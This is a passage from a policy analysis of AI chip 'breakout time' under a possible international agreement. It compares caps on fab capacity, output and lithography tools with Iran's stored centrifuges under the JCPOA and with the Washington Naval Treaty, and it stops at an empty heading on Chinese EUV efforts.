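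This comparison may understate how fast Iran could reinstall its centrifuges, as the Brookings author partly concedes. Sanctions may have limited the earlier pace, whereas the stored machines already existed. In the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran’s Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, called it plausible that Iran could reinstall all the dismantled machines within 45 days, as Salehi had threatened. For the IR-1s alone, that would be about sixteen times the record pace. Heinonen cited Iran's experience with over 20,000 centrifuges, which makes a faster pace likely but one that fast unlikely.

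The next table starts from the deal's limits and adds reinstallation to the simplified model. It counts each machine's output from the day of installation and assumes that an IR-2m produces 4 SWU a year.

| Machines that Iran reinstalls | Breakout time in months |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3 |
| 340 IR-1s a month, the rate that Strategic Simplicity assumes | 8.1 |
| 500 IR-1s a month, the record pace that Brookings reports | 7.5 |
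| 1,000 IR-2ms, spread over six months | 7.1 |
| 12,000 IR-1s in 45 days, as in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies brief | 3.6 |

Even at the pace the defenders cited, breakout time falls by almost three months. A thousand IR-2ms shorten it slightly more than three or four thousand IR-1s do, so destroying only the IR-2ms would have removed much of the risk. Albright's concern was therefore reasonable, even if Heinonen's 45-day figure was not.

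The deal's defenders also argued that inspectors would notice immediately if Iran began moving thousands of centrifuges. This is convincing, but immediate detection would only let other governments use the full breakout time to respond. It wouldn't make that time longer.

Their best argument was that if Iran had destroyed its spare IR-1s, it would have demanded factories to replace machines that wore out. Legitimate production on that scale would have made it harder for intelligence agencies to spot centrifuges intended for a hidden site, which the Brookings author considered the greater danger. This is a good reason to keep some spare IR-1s, but it doesn't explain why Iran needed 12,000 of them, or any IR-2ms.

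The same argument came up again when governments tried to revive the deal. JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank that opposed the revival, assumed that Iran would need only three weeks to reinstall its newer centrifuges from storage. It put the total breakout time at 6.5 months, although its steps add up to 26 weeks, or six months. Most of that time was for making low-enriched uranium, which these more powerful machines would do faster.

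### What happened to the stored machines

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the main limits for another year, then began to exceed them in steps from July 2019.

Iran first built up its uranium stock, which required no reinstallation because the permitted centrifuges only had to keep running. Albright and Burkhard estimate in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* that the breakout time had fallen to 3.8 months by late February 2020. In August 2020 the stock was about ten times the permitted size, according to *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2020). Iran had eliminated most of the breakout time added by the deal before it brought many centrifuges back into use.

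The stored machines returned more gradually. In autumn 2019 Iran began refitting two test cascades, one of 164 IR-2ms and one of 164 IR-4s, another advanced model. In November 2020 it started enriching uranium in the main underground plant with 174 IR-2ms. The next month Iran's parliament ordered the use of at least 1,000 of them within three months. By the end of March 2021 almost 700 IR-2ms, in four cascades, were enriching uranium there. Iran had therefore added about 115 a month since November, somewhat fewer than the 167 a month in the table. It could probably have gone faster, because it was putting pressure on other governments rather than racing to build a bomb.

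The remaining IR-1s became less important as Iran built better machines. By June 2025 its best centrifuges were about six times as efficient as those of 2015, according to Foreign Affairs, and it was installing about six cascades a month.

There is no public count of the original stored centrifuges that survive. IAEA monitoring of centrifuge production largely ended in 2021, and inspectors withdrew from the enrichment sites after Israel and the United States attacked the sites in June 2025. That September, for the first time in over 15 years, Albright's institute declined to estimate Iran's breakout time. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the institute did not know which undeployed centrifuges still existed and worked. More air strikes followed in February 2026. In May, Menton and Tabaar (2026) warned in *Two Wars Later, Iran’s Nuclear Question Is Still on the Table* that Iran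 might begin quietly rebuilding its programme.

### What carries over to chip factories

The deal's most transferable lesson is to limit stocks and production together. In the formula for chip breakout, low-enriched uranium corresponds to the stock (S) and centrifuge capacity to production (r). In the reference case, a stock of 800,000 H100-equivalents would cut the breakout time of a fab with 2,000 wafers a month from 22.7 months to 9.3. A limit on fabs could therefore lose most of its effect even while the fabs complied, as happened with Iran's uranium.

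Storing machines lengthens breakout only by the time it takes to get them working again. Estimates of that time for the same Iranian centrifuges ranged from 45 days to more than two years, and nobody had tested the estimates. Negotiators of a chip agreement could ask for a supervised trial in which a fab reinstalls a few stored machines and inspectors record how long each takes to work properly again.

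Iran had thousands of nearly identical centrifuges, and each reinstalled cascade added to its output. A chip fab may have only a few hundred major tools, but they are of dozens of kinds, and a wafer has to pass through most of them. A fab with 95 percent of its tools reinstalled might still produce nothing if the missing ones included all its scanners for the finest layers. Storing a few essential tools could therefore delay a fab more than storing the same share of centrifuges delayed Iran. But the delay would disappear if the state had a hidden substitute for those tools.

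The case against destroying equipment is also weaker for some chipmaking tools. Iran could make its own centrifuges, so if the spares had been destroyed, it would have demanded to make more. A state that can't build EUV scanners would have to ask to import replacements, which other governments could count and refuse.

The largest difference between uranium and AI chips is in the breakout quantity, Q. Experts disagreed about whether Iran could build a bomb with less than 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, but the amount physically required did not change during the deal. For AI chips, Q falls as training becomes more efficient, and r rises with better designs. Iran's machines improved as well, and Strategic Simplicity estimates that even a new deal that left Iran with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium would now give a breakout time of only six or seven months. The JCPOA could set its limits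 at 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kg of enriched uranium for a decade because its negotiators knew how much uranium a bomb needed and could restrict research on better machines. Under an AI agreement with equally fixed limits, breakout time would probably shrink from the first year, even if every member complied.

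## Caps on chipmaking capacity and output

The Iran deal capped the number of centrifuges that Iran could run. An AI agreement could similarly limit a fab's output (the AI chips it makes), its use (the wafers it starts) or its installed capacity (the wafers it could process if all its tools ran). Any of these caps can reduce the number of AI chips a state makes while it complies, but only a cap on installed capacity reliably limits how many it can make after it leaves the agreement.

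### What each cap does to breakout time

The next table applies the caps to the reference state, which starts with tools for 20,000 wafers a month.

| Cap | Wafer starts per month after withdrawal | Breakout time in months |
|---|---|---|
| No AI chips, but unlimited chips of other kinds | 20,000 | 7.7 |
| 2,000 wafer starts a month, with idle tools ready to run | 20,000 | 7.7 |
| 2,000 wafer starts a month, with idle tools that take five months to restart | 2,000, rising to 20,000 after five months | 10.4 |
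| Tools for only 2,000 wafers a month | 2,000 | 22.7 |

Even a complete ban on making AI chips adds nothing to the breakout time, because the fabs in the reference case were making phone and computer chips before the breakout. A small quota for AI chips could be worse than a ban, because the state would already have a finished design, photomasks and staff who knew the product. It could then skip the two months of preparation, which would cut its breakout time to 5.7 months if it could expand its memory supply and packaging just as quickly.

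A cap on wafer starts lengthens breakout only if idle tools are slow to restart. CNAS reports that TSMC was using around 70 percent of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025 and was close to full capacity, or above it, by late that year. A fab that had run at a tenth of its capacity for years would also have to hire and train people, so it would probably take longer to reach full output, but negotiators would have little evidence on how much longer.

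Removing tools gives by far the longest breakout time, as long as the state can't get them back. That depends on whether it stores, destroys or exports them. To choose a cap, negotiators can rearrange the breakout formula for a state without stocks:

W = Q / [h × (T − F)]

Here W is the number of wafer starts permitted per month and h is the number of H100-equivalents per wafer. With the reference inputs, the cap is about 5,600 wafers a month for a breakout time of one year and about 1,900 for two years.

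Output caps are still useful because they can keep breakout time from shrinking during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development, one of them six months behind the other. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the longer a country waits before secretly resuming development, the faster it progresses. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it resumed after two years. In Gan's example, the agreement is no longer worth the cost of monitoring after 18.9 months. The numbers are illustrative, but the same effect would occur in any pause during which chips accumulate. An output cap that kept total computing power constant would prevent it, even though the cap would not slow the fabs themselves.

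### What existing proposals would cap

Article VI, paragraph 7 of the MIRI draft allows the Executive Council to limit the number of AI chips made each year, leaving room to replace old chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". The stated purpose is to prevent a build-up of "excess chip production capacity" that could allow a rapid breakout. But the limit applies to production rather than capacity, so a fab could make its quota of AI chips, fill the rest of its lines with phone chips and still comply. The Council also doesn't have to set a limit, and the United States or China could block one.

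Paragraph 4(b) could do more to limit capacity. It makes each transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, including transfers within a country, depend on the Council's consensus and the recipient's withdrawal risk. A Chinese toolmaker would therefore need American consent to supply a Chinese fab, and vice versa. In practice, the rule could freeze capacity at its level when the agreement began.

Paragraph 6 may leave a gap because it lets members trade equipment for making advanced chips other than AI chips, and much of this equipment can also make AI chips. Scher and colleagues leave the definitions to an annex that they have not drafted. Unless the annex treats every tool suitable for AI dies as AI equipment, a state could expand its fabs to make phone chips and later switch those fabs to AI chips.

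Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026 and found production caps in only two, the MIRI draft and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Under the latter, governments would agree on national quotas for high-performance AI chips and license the manufacturers. Its models include the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets annual production quotas for controlled drugs according to expected legitimate use, and OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. Al Ramiah and colleagues mainly want to slow the growth of computing power. An output quota suits that purpose, but for breakout it has the same weakness as paragraph 7.

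### Measuring what a fab could make

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, objects that AI doesn't suit the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control. It regards AI as a general-purpose capability and says countries compete over inputs such as computing power, fabs and talent. The objection is reasonable against counting AI systems but much weaker against a cap on fabs, because fabs contain large machines that inspectors can count.

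Counting machines is only the start, because a wafer passes through some kinds of tool many times. For each kind,

wafers per month = tools × wafer passes per tool per day × 30 / passes that each wafer needs

and the fab's capacity is the smallest of the results. With the 81 masks of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, each wafer needs about 81 exposures. At 20,000 wafers a month, that is 54,000 exposures a day. If one scanner could make 3,000 exposures a day, a round number chosen for illustration, the reference state would need 18 scanners.

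With two scanners, the state could process about 2,200 wafers a month and its breakout time would be 21 months. A third scanner that inspectors had missed would reduce this to 16 months, if the other tools could keep up. The smaller the permitted fab, the more accurate the count has to be. Real fabs use several kinds of scanner for different layers, so inspectors would have to count each kind separately.

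Inspectors would also have to estimate how fast the tools could run. The operator's normal production rate would be too low an estimate, since a state in a hurry could raise output by postponing maintenance. A better test would be to run the line at full speed for a week or two under supervision and record which tools limited output.

Production records can support these checks. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that chipmakers log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger. Inspectors would compare the ledger with factory and shipping records, partly through surprise audits. This would give a good picture of use and output, but if a state had idle tools, even accurate records could show far less than its full capacity.

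### Which unit to count

Whatever unit a treaty uses, technical progress will change how much AI computing power it represents.

| Unit | How inspectors could measure it | What could raise AI computing power under a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts per month | Compare batch records with wafer purchases and camera footage | Higher yield, better chip designs |
| Scanners | Count the machines and check serial numbers | Faster scanners, fewer exposures per wafer, higher yield, better designs |
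| Exposures per day | Test each scanner's top speed and read sealed counters | Fewer exposures per wafer, higher yield, better designs |
| Area of good dies per month | Count the dies that pass testing and multiply by their size | Better designs |
| H100-equivalents per year | Count finished accelerators and test their speed | Chips that are more useful than their rated speed suggests |

Scanners are the easiest to count, but a cap on their number is also the most likely to let capacity grow unnoticed. If an upgrade made every scanner 20 percent faster, capacity could rise by 20 percent without any new machines. A cap on exposures per day would limit the gain from that upgrade, but not from a process that needed fewer exposures per wafer. Reducing that number from 81 to 70 would allow 16 percent more wafers under the same cap. The treaty would also have to give an EUV exposure more weight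 than a DUV exposure, because one EUV exposure can replace several DUV exposures.

Die area and H100-equivalents drift less because they are closer to the finished product. A million H100s contain about 800 square metres of logic dies, and a cap on the area of good dies would account for any improvement in yield. But these units measure what a fab has made, and a state that has withdrawn from the treaty can ignore limits on output. A treaty could cap both capacity, measured in the exposures per day that the installed scanners could make, and yearly output, measured in H100-equivalents.

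Chip design is probably the largest source of drift. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of NVIDIA's data-centre chips in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years. If H100-equivalents per wafer grew as fast, the breakout time of a fab capped at 2,000 wafers a month would fall from 22.7 months to 14.3 after the first doubling and to 7.5 after five years. By then, the cap would no longer lengthen breakout relative to the original fab of 20,000 wafers a month.

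This somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the doubling time is for whole chips, and newer chips contain more silicon. But even if output per wafer doubled only half as often, after five years breakout time would be 11 months. Negotiators would have to lower the cap regularly or restrict chip design as well.

A quota in H100-equivalents would also influence which chips a state designed. The unit compares speed in 8-bit arithmetic, but NVIDIA's chips have supported 4-bit arithmetic directly since 2024, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe. A state could design a chip that was slow at 8 bits and very fast at 4, which would use up little of the quota. Inspectors would need to test each chip in several kinds of arithmetic and count it by its best result.

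### How navies built around the Washington Treaty

Warship designers responded to a similar measure in the 1920s. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to stop a race in battleship building. They wanted to limit fighting strength, which has no natural unit, and so they limited tonnage. The treaty, whose text is in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at these totals:

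| Country | Total capital-ship tonnage |
|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 |
| France | 175,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With some exceptions, states could replace a ship only when it was 20 years old, and they had to tell each other the size and dates of its replacement.

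The negotiators chose to measure ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew and ammunition but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. The naval history site Naval Gazing (2018) calls this a useful compromise, although no ship was ever in that condition. Navies that sailed long distances needed more fuel, and counting it would have left them less weight for guns and armour.

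Designers soon exploited the definition. Britain's Nelson-class battleships carried water in their torpedo defences that could also serve as reserve boiler water, so it didn't count toward their displacement. Japan designed the aircraft carrier *Ryūjō* to stay under 10,000 tons because the limits on carriers didn't apply below that size. The treaty also let states turn some surplus capital ships into carriers, which, according to the U.S. Navy, encouraged them to convert hulls they would otherwise have scrapped.

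The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many each navy could build. Navies then competed to build cruisers of exactly that size. Some also cheated. Italy's Zara class exceeded 11,000 tons, and Naval Gazing describes Japan's Mogami class as probably the worst violation of the tonnage limit.

Fleets with equal numbers of ships could also differ in strength. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* compares the American and British fleets of the early 1930s. They had the same number of capital ships, but the American ships had over 35 percent more heavy guns. The American ships could fire only about 10 percent more shells by weight.

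A conference in Geneva failed to agree on limits for cruisers in 1927. The London treaty of 1930 closed part of this gap by limiting the number of heavy cruisers and the total tonnage of light ones (Naval Gazing, 2019). The treaty also stopped the replacement of capital ships until the end of 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later.

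The Washington Naval Treaty ended the battleship race for over a decade, even though tonnage was a poor measure of strength. The United States gave up 30 existing or planned capital ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17. This suggests that a chip treaty could work even if it has to rely on an imperfect unit. The cruiser race that followed suggests that a chip treaty should cap every category that can substitute for the restricted one, including fabs that officially make only phone chips. A scanner cap would also need a strict replacement rule, or states would exchange each old scanner for the fastest new one.

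The precedent is weaker in two respects. The Washington treaty required a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. At the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, chips would become almost 50 times as fast over eight years, so a chip treaty would need reviews at least every year or two. The Washington treaty also limited warships but not the shipyards that built them, which makes it similar to a cap on AI chips that leaves the fabs intact. The Japanese admiral Yamamoto Isoroku thought the treaty served Japan well, because American industry could have outbuilt Japan by far more than the agreed ratio.

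### Dividing capacity between unequal states

The Washington ratios limited Japan to three-fifths of the American tonnage. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of Japan's delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a smaller fleet because the Americans would have to reduce theirs too. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and their resentment contributed to Japan's withdrawal.

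Chip treaty caps set in proportion to existing capacity would be easy to calculate but would make China's disadvantage permanent. Equal caps would require far deeper cuts from Taiwan than from states with small industries. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that because China is behind in AI hardware, it gains from slowing everyone else down while it tries to catch up. That is a serious risk if a treaty caps only finished chips, but a cap on chipmaking tools would also limit China's ability to catch up.

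A treaty could also give each state the same breakout time. If that time were one year, each state could keep enough capacity to make about 167,000 H100-equivalents a month after a breakout. That is 5,600 wafers a month for a state that gets 30 H100-equivalents from each wafer, and 16,700 for one that gets 10, roughly the level of Huawei's recent designs. The less advanced state would have more wafers for its phones and cars, which might make the treaty easier to accept.

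The state would also have a reason to hide progress in its yields and chip designs. If it reached 30 H100-equivalents per wafer, its breakout time would drop from 12 months to 8. Negotiators should therefore base each cap on the best yields and designs that the state could plausibly achieve before the next review. They should also consider allies that might leave the treaty together. Two states that each produce 2,000 wafers a month would have breakout times of 22.7 months separately, but 14.3 months if they pooled their output.

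### The cost to other chip users

A cap on AI chips would probably help makers of other electronics, because their products use the same scarce wafers and memory. CNAS reports that analysts expected memory shortages and high prices to shrink the personal computer market by 11 percent and the smartphone market by 13 percent in 2026. A cap on fab capacity would probably hurt these makers, because the reference state would give up 18,000 wafers a month of phone and computer chips to prevent the production of AI chips that it isn't currently making.

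Such losses can spread well beyond the chip industry. In 2021, carmakers lost an estimated $210 billion because they were short of chips that often cost only a few dollars each. Most chips in cars are made with older processes, which a cap on advanced fabs could exempt, but phones and computers depend much more on advanced processes.

Replacement quotas would allow existing AI services to continue, but they would still require a lot of chipmaking capacity. If the world's stock of roughly 38 million H100-equivalents lasts five years on average, replacing it takes 7.6 million H100-equivalents a year, or about 21,000 wafers a month at 30 per wafer. A single state that made all the replacements would already have AI wafers on its lines and could reach the breakout quantity in 1.6 months. If ten states shared the production equally, each would need about 16 months.

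Governments could also compensate the owners of fabs. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which paid farmers to grow less. In the United States some payment would probably be unavoidable, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, as Scher and colleagues note about AI data centres. At IAPS's prices for a new fab, nine-tenths of the machines would cost roughly $6 billion to $14 billion, before any payment for lost profits. A large state could afford that, but the money would not replace the chips that phone makers would lose.

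Under a cap on each state's production, members could keep world output up by sharing chips, with each state guaranteed a supply from the others' fabs. This works only if enough states have fabs. At 5,600 wafers a month per state, 15 states would be needed to match TSMC's Fab 18 alone, and most of them would have to build their first advanced fab.

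## Process-node ceilings and bans on EUV lithography

An agreement could limit how much computing power each wafer yields instead of how many wafers a fab can process. A node ceiling would bar members from making chips with a process finer than a chosen generation, such as 28 or 14 nanometres. Coarser processes fit fewer transistors on a die, so a state would need more wafers to reach the breakout quantity.

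Like a cap on wafer starts, a process-node ceiling on production stops constraining a state that withdraws from the treaty, unless its fabs lack the tools for finer work. EUV scanners are the obvious tools to ban, and Barnett and colleagues list restricting access to them among the ways to control chip production.

### Computing power per wafer

NVIDIA has made data-centre chips at all four generations that negotiators would probably consider, and its published specifications show how density has changed.

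| Node | NVIDIA chip | Million transistors per mm² | Energy efficiency relative to 5 nm | H100-equivalents per wafer | Breakout time in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | M40 (2015) | 13 | 8% | 4 | 18.5 |
| 14 nm class | V100 (2017) | 26 | 27% | 8 | 12.3 |
| 7 nm | A100 (2020) | 66 | 70% | 20 | 8.5 |
| 5 nm class | H100 (2022) | 98 | 100% | 30 | 7.7 |

The efficiency column is the product of the power savings TSMC has advertised from one process to the next. The last two columns apply to the reference state, with 20,000 wafers a month. They assume a modern chip design with the H100's die size, yield and clock speed, so computing power rises in proportion to density.

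The older V100 has about a quarter of the H100's transistor density but only about an eighth of its speed in 16-bit arithmetic, because NVIDIA's later designs get more arithmetic out of each transistor. A state that broke out could use a current design on the old process, so for a 14-nanometre ceiling, a breakout time of 12.3 months is the safer estimate than the 19.2 months implied by the V100's speed.

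A tenfold loss of computing power per wafer has the same effect as a tenfold cut in wafers. Suppose 28-nanometre chips also ran a quarter slower than the H100. Each wafer would then yield 3 H100-equivalents instead of 30, and

T = 6 + 1,000,000 / (20,000 × 3) = 22.7 months,

exactly as if the state had kept its 5-nanometre process and lost nine-tenths of its wafers.

The two limits differ in what the state must do besides making wafers. At 28 nanometres, matching a million H100s would take about ten million accelerators, each of which needs packaging and memory. They would use roughly 13 gigawatts, compared with about 1.1 for the H100s. A state that broke out under a node ceiling would therefore find its chips harder to hide and power, even if breakout took the same time as under the other limit.

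### Why node names make poor treaty terms

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is called N+3, a name that doesn't specify a size in nanometres. When Huawei put an N+3 chip in a phone in late 2025, some observers guessed that the process was 5-nanometre, and others 6-nanometre or an improved 7-nanometre. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it as a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology, still well short of the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. If a treaty banned "5-nanometre chips" without defining the term, the two sides could argue for years about whether the ban covered N+3.

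The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, defines "advanced computer chips" as those made at the 28-nanometre node or a more advanced one, which by itself forbids nothing. It defines AI chips as a subset of advanced chips, so, read literally, a 40-nanometre accelerator would not be an AI chip, however fast it was. If such accelerators had half the density of 28-nanometre chips, the reference state would need 31 months to break out with them. The gap is therefore small, but defining AI chips by their speed could close it.

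Physical measurements are better than node names, though some can mislead. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open a Huawei phone chip made by SMIC and measured it under an electron microscope. The distance between neighbouring wires in its finest layer was 32.5 nanometres, compared with 36 in Intel's newest processors. By that measure SMIC is ahead of Intel, but Intel's process, 18A, can fit about 60 percent more transistors into the same area.

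Gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, is a more sensible measure for ranking SMIC and TSMC, but it understates later progress. It is 57 nanometres in SMIC's N+3, the same as in TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC could eventually raise transistor density by 44 percent, mainly by making each row of transistors narrower, while reducing gate pitch only to 53 nanometres.

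Transistor density is the measure closest to what a treaty needs to limit. Ahmad and Wagner calculate it from two standard circuits, weighting a simple logic gate at 60 percent and a storage circuit at 40 percent. They get 113 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 108 million for N6. Real chips are less dense than their process allows, so a treaty should define density by the standard circuits, not by an average over the whole chip.

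The ceiling should also count each layer of silicon separately. Huawei has begun stacking two layers of logic in its phone chips, a technique it calls LogicFolding, and counts the transistors in both layers against the area of one. According to Epoch AI, this raised its stated density from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026. But two layers use twice as much wafer area, so stacking does little to increase computing power per wafer.

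These measurements describe only the chips a fab already makes, but breakout time depends on what it could make, so a treaty must also define the tools it covers. Export controls offer models. American rules treat a logic chip as advanced if its process is 16/14 nanometres or below, or if its transistors are non-planar, which usually means they are fins that stand up from the silicon. American and Dutch rules classify scanners by wavelength and by overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places one exposure on top of another. In 2023 the Dutch government began requiring licences for immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or better. The American government also restricted less accurate machines, with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometres, if they were going to advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch extended their controls to older models in September 2024.

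Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stockpile machines, according to an April 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. The report recommends controlling scanners by measurable performance, regardless of what the buyer says the machine is for. Declared purpose is a weak test because a machine can be tried on more advanced chips, as SMIC has been doing by testing a scanner designed for 28-nanometre chips on 7-nanometre ones. Better software or parts can also improve a scanner's overlay, so a treaty limit should apply to the best performance a machine could achieve after an upgrade.

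### How multi-patterning works

The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from its optics:

finest pitch = 2 × k × wavelength / NA

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process but can't fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. With 193-nanometre light and an NA of 1.35, an immersion DUV scanner has a theoretical minimum pitch of 71 nanometres, or closer to 80 in practice. For a standard EUV scanner, with an NA of 0.33, the theoretical minimum is 20 nanometres.

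SMIC's 32.5-nanometre wires are therefore far beyond a single DUV exposure. Chipmakers get past the limit with self-aligned double patterning:

1. The scanner prints parallel ridges 80 nanometres apart in a temporary material.
2. A deposition machine coats the ridges with a thin film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces, which leaves a thin wall on each side of every ridge.
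4. A further etch removes the ridges. Two walls remain for each ridge, so the walls are 40 nanometres apart.
5. The walls act as a stencil for etching the layer below, and extra exposures cut the resulting lines to length.

Repeating steps 2 to 4, with the walls as the new ridges, quarters the original pitch, for example from 130 nanometres to 32.5. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC uses this quadruple patterning for its finest wires and transistor fins, and double patterning for the next two wiring layers. For less regular patterns, a chipmaker can divide the design among several masks and print them one after another, which requires accurate overlay.

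Multi-patterning takes extra scanner time. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the AEI report estimates that the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four times as many exposures on a DUV machine. Overall, Chinese fabs would use one and a half to two times as many immersion-scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Multi-patterning also needs many more deposition and etching steps, but Chinese toolmakers are much stronger in those areas than in lithography.

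The larger loss is in yield. Lapedus, in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, quotes yield estimates by the consultant Sam Wang for three Huawei chips, from a phone processor to a large AI accelerator. The estimates range from 46 down to 25 percent at 7 nanometres, and from 36 down to 15 percent at 5 nanometres. The next table uses the lowest figure in each range as the yield of H100-sized dies in the reference fab.

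| Process | Share of good dies | H100-equivalents per wafer | Breakout time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm with EUV | 58% | 30 | 7.7 |
| 7 nm with DUV, mature yield | 58% | 20 | 8.5 |
| 7 nm with DUV, Wang's yield | 25% | 8.7 | 11.8 |
| 5 nm with DUV, Wang's yield | 15% | 7.8 | 12.4 |

At these yields, moving from 7 to 5 nanometres without EUV would reduce the computing power from each wafer. A state trying to break out quickly would do better to stay at 7 nanometres, so banning 5-nanometre DUV production while allowing 7-nanometre production would do little to lengthen breakout.

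### What SMIC and Huawei have achieved

SMIC began shipping 7-nanometre chips in 2022 and has since produced two improved versions of the process. The second, N+3, matches the density of TSMC's N6, which uses EUV, but chips made with it don't perform as well as the newest chips from other companies. Ahmad and Wagner report that Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more work than the Kirin's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core design rather than SMIC's process.

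Huawei's current flagship AI chip, the Ascend 950, uses SMIC's N+3 process. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at 5-to-7-nanometre-class processes until at least the end of the decade. The technology is also spreading within China because the government has directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to another chipmaker, Hua Hong.

Analysts disagree about how many advanced chips China can make without EUV. The AEI report gives one of the higher estimates. By its calculation, Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024 alone. Each could in theory make up to 2.4 million exposures a year, and together they could support production of several million 7-nanometre-class wafers. According to the report, China's whole fleet of several hundred scanners could "almost certainly" print the 1.6 million AI dies that Huawei wanted in 2026.

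Epoch AI is more sceptical. It estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of NVIDIA's in computing power, and says the share would be around 1 percent through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

These estimates are compatible, because AEI counts what the scanners could print and Epoch AI counts finished accelerators. AEI's figure for the 2024 purchases is certainly too high as a forecast. If, for illustration, a 7-nanometre wafer takes 50 immersion exposures, 90 scanners running nonstop could process 360,000 wafers a month. That is six times the capacity SemiAnalysis analysts expect SMIC to have in 2026. Even if the scanners ran at half that speed, China would have far more of them than it needs for a breakout. Memory supply and yield limit its output, and both could improve.

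### What an EUV ban would and would not prevent

A ban on EUV alone would add little to the breakout time of a skilled chipmaker. TSMC made the A100 on a 7-nanometre process without EUV, and a reference fab that matched TSMC's performance would break out in 8.5 months instead of 7.7. If the fab had SMIC's difficulties, it would take about a year. The ban would not change China's breakout time, because China has no production EUV scanners.

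The EUV ban would do more to stop breakout times from shrinking. TSMC's 3-nanometre process fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, twice the density of SMIC's N+3. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly that lead through 2030. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach 138 million and then 164 million without EUV, but only by accepting more masks, higher costs and smaller margins for error. Density could still rise under a ban, though much more slowly.

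The ban would also make a cap on wafers more effective. A state limited to 2,000 wafers a month and using the newest designs, at 60 H100-equivalents per wafer, would break out in 14.3 months. If the ban held it to 20 H100-equivalents per wafer, breakout would take 31 months. All of this assumes that the state can't recover its EUV scanners.

For civilian users, the ban would mainly mean slower devices with shorter battery life. The Kirin 9030 Pro gives a rough idea of the phones that DUV-only production would allow. Data centres for permitted AI services would use more electricity for the same work, and memory makers would have to redesign products that now rely on EUV.

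### What limiting immersion DUV would cost

Since immersion scanners can make 7-nanometre chips, an effective ceiling at 28 nanometres has to limit them as well as EUV scanners. Immersion scanners print the finest layers of modern memory and of most logic chips at about 40 nanometres and below, so a complete ban would stop production of chips for cars, phones and ordinary computers. ASML would also lose a large part of its business. It shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, and its sales of all products to China were nearly $12 billion, more than a third of its revenue.

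A cheaper option is to let each state keep only as many immersion scanners as its 28-nanometre production needs. Suppose a 28-nanometre wafer takes 10 immersion exposures and a 7-nanometre wafer takes 50. The scanners for 20,000 wafers a month at 28 nanometres could process only 4,000 at 7 nanometres. With a mature yield, those 4,000 wafers would provide 80,000 H100-equivalents a month, the same as 20,000 wafers at 28 nanometres, so switching to the finer process would not shorten the breakout time of 18.5 months.

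A scanner allowance based on civilian demand works much less well for a state with a large civilian industry. If the state made 200,000 wafers a month at 28 nanometres, its scanners could process 40,000 a month at 7 nanometres, and it would break out in 8.9 months even with Wang's low yield. It would need other tools and a working 7-nanometre process, but China already has the process. The allowance would therefore restrain small producers far more than China. For the largest producers, negotiators would have to accept a shorter breakout time, reduce civilian production or place the scanners under much closer control.

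Restricting lithography tools to less precise overlay (the alignment between layers) could lengthen breakout slightly, because 28-nanometre chips tolerate alignment errors that would ruin a quadruple-patterned layer. SMIC's experiments suggest that this restriction would lower yields but not prevent 7-nanometre production.

### China's progress towards its own EUV scanners

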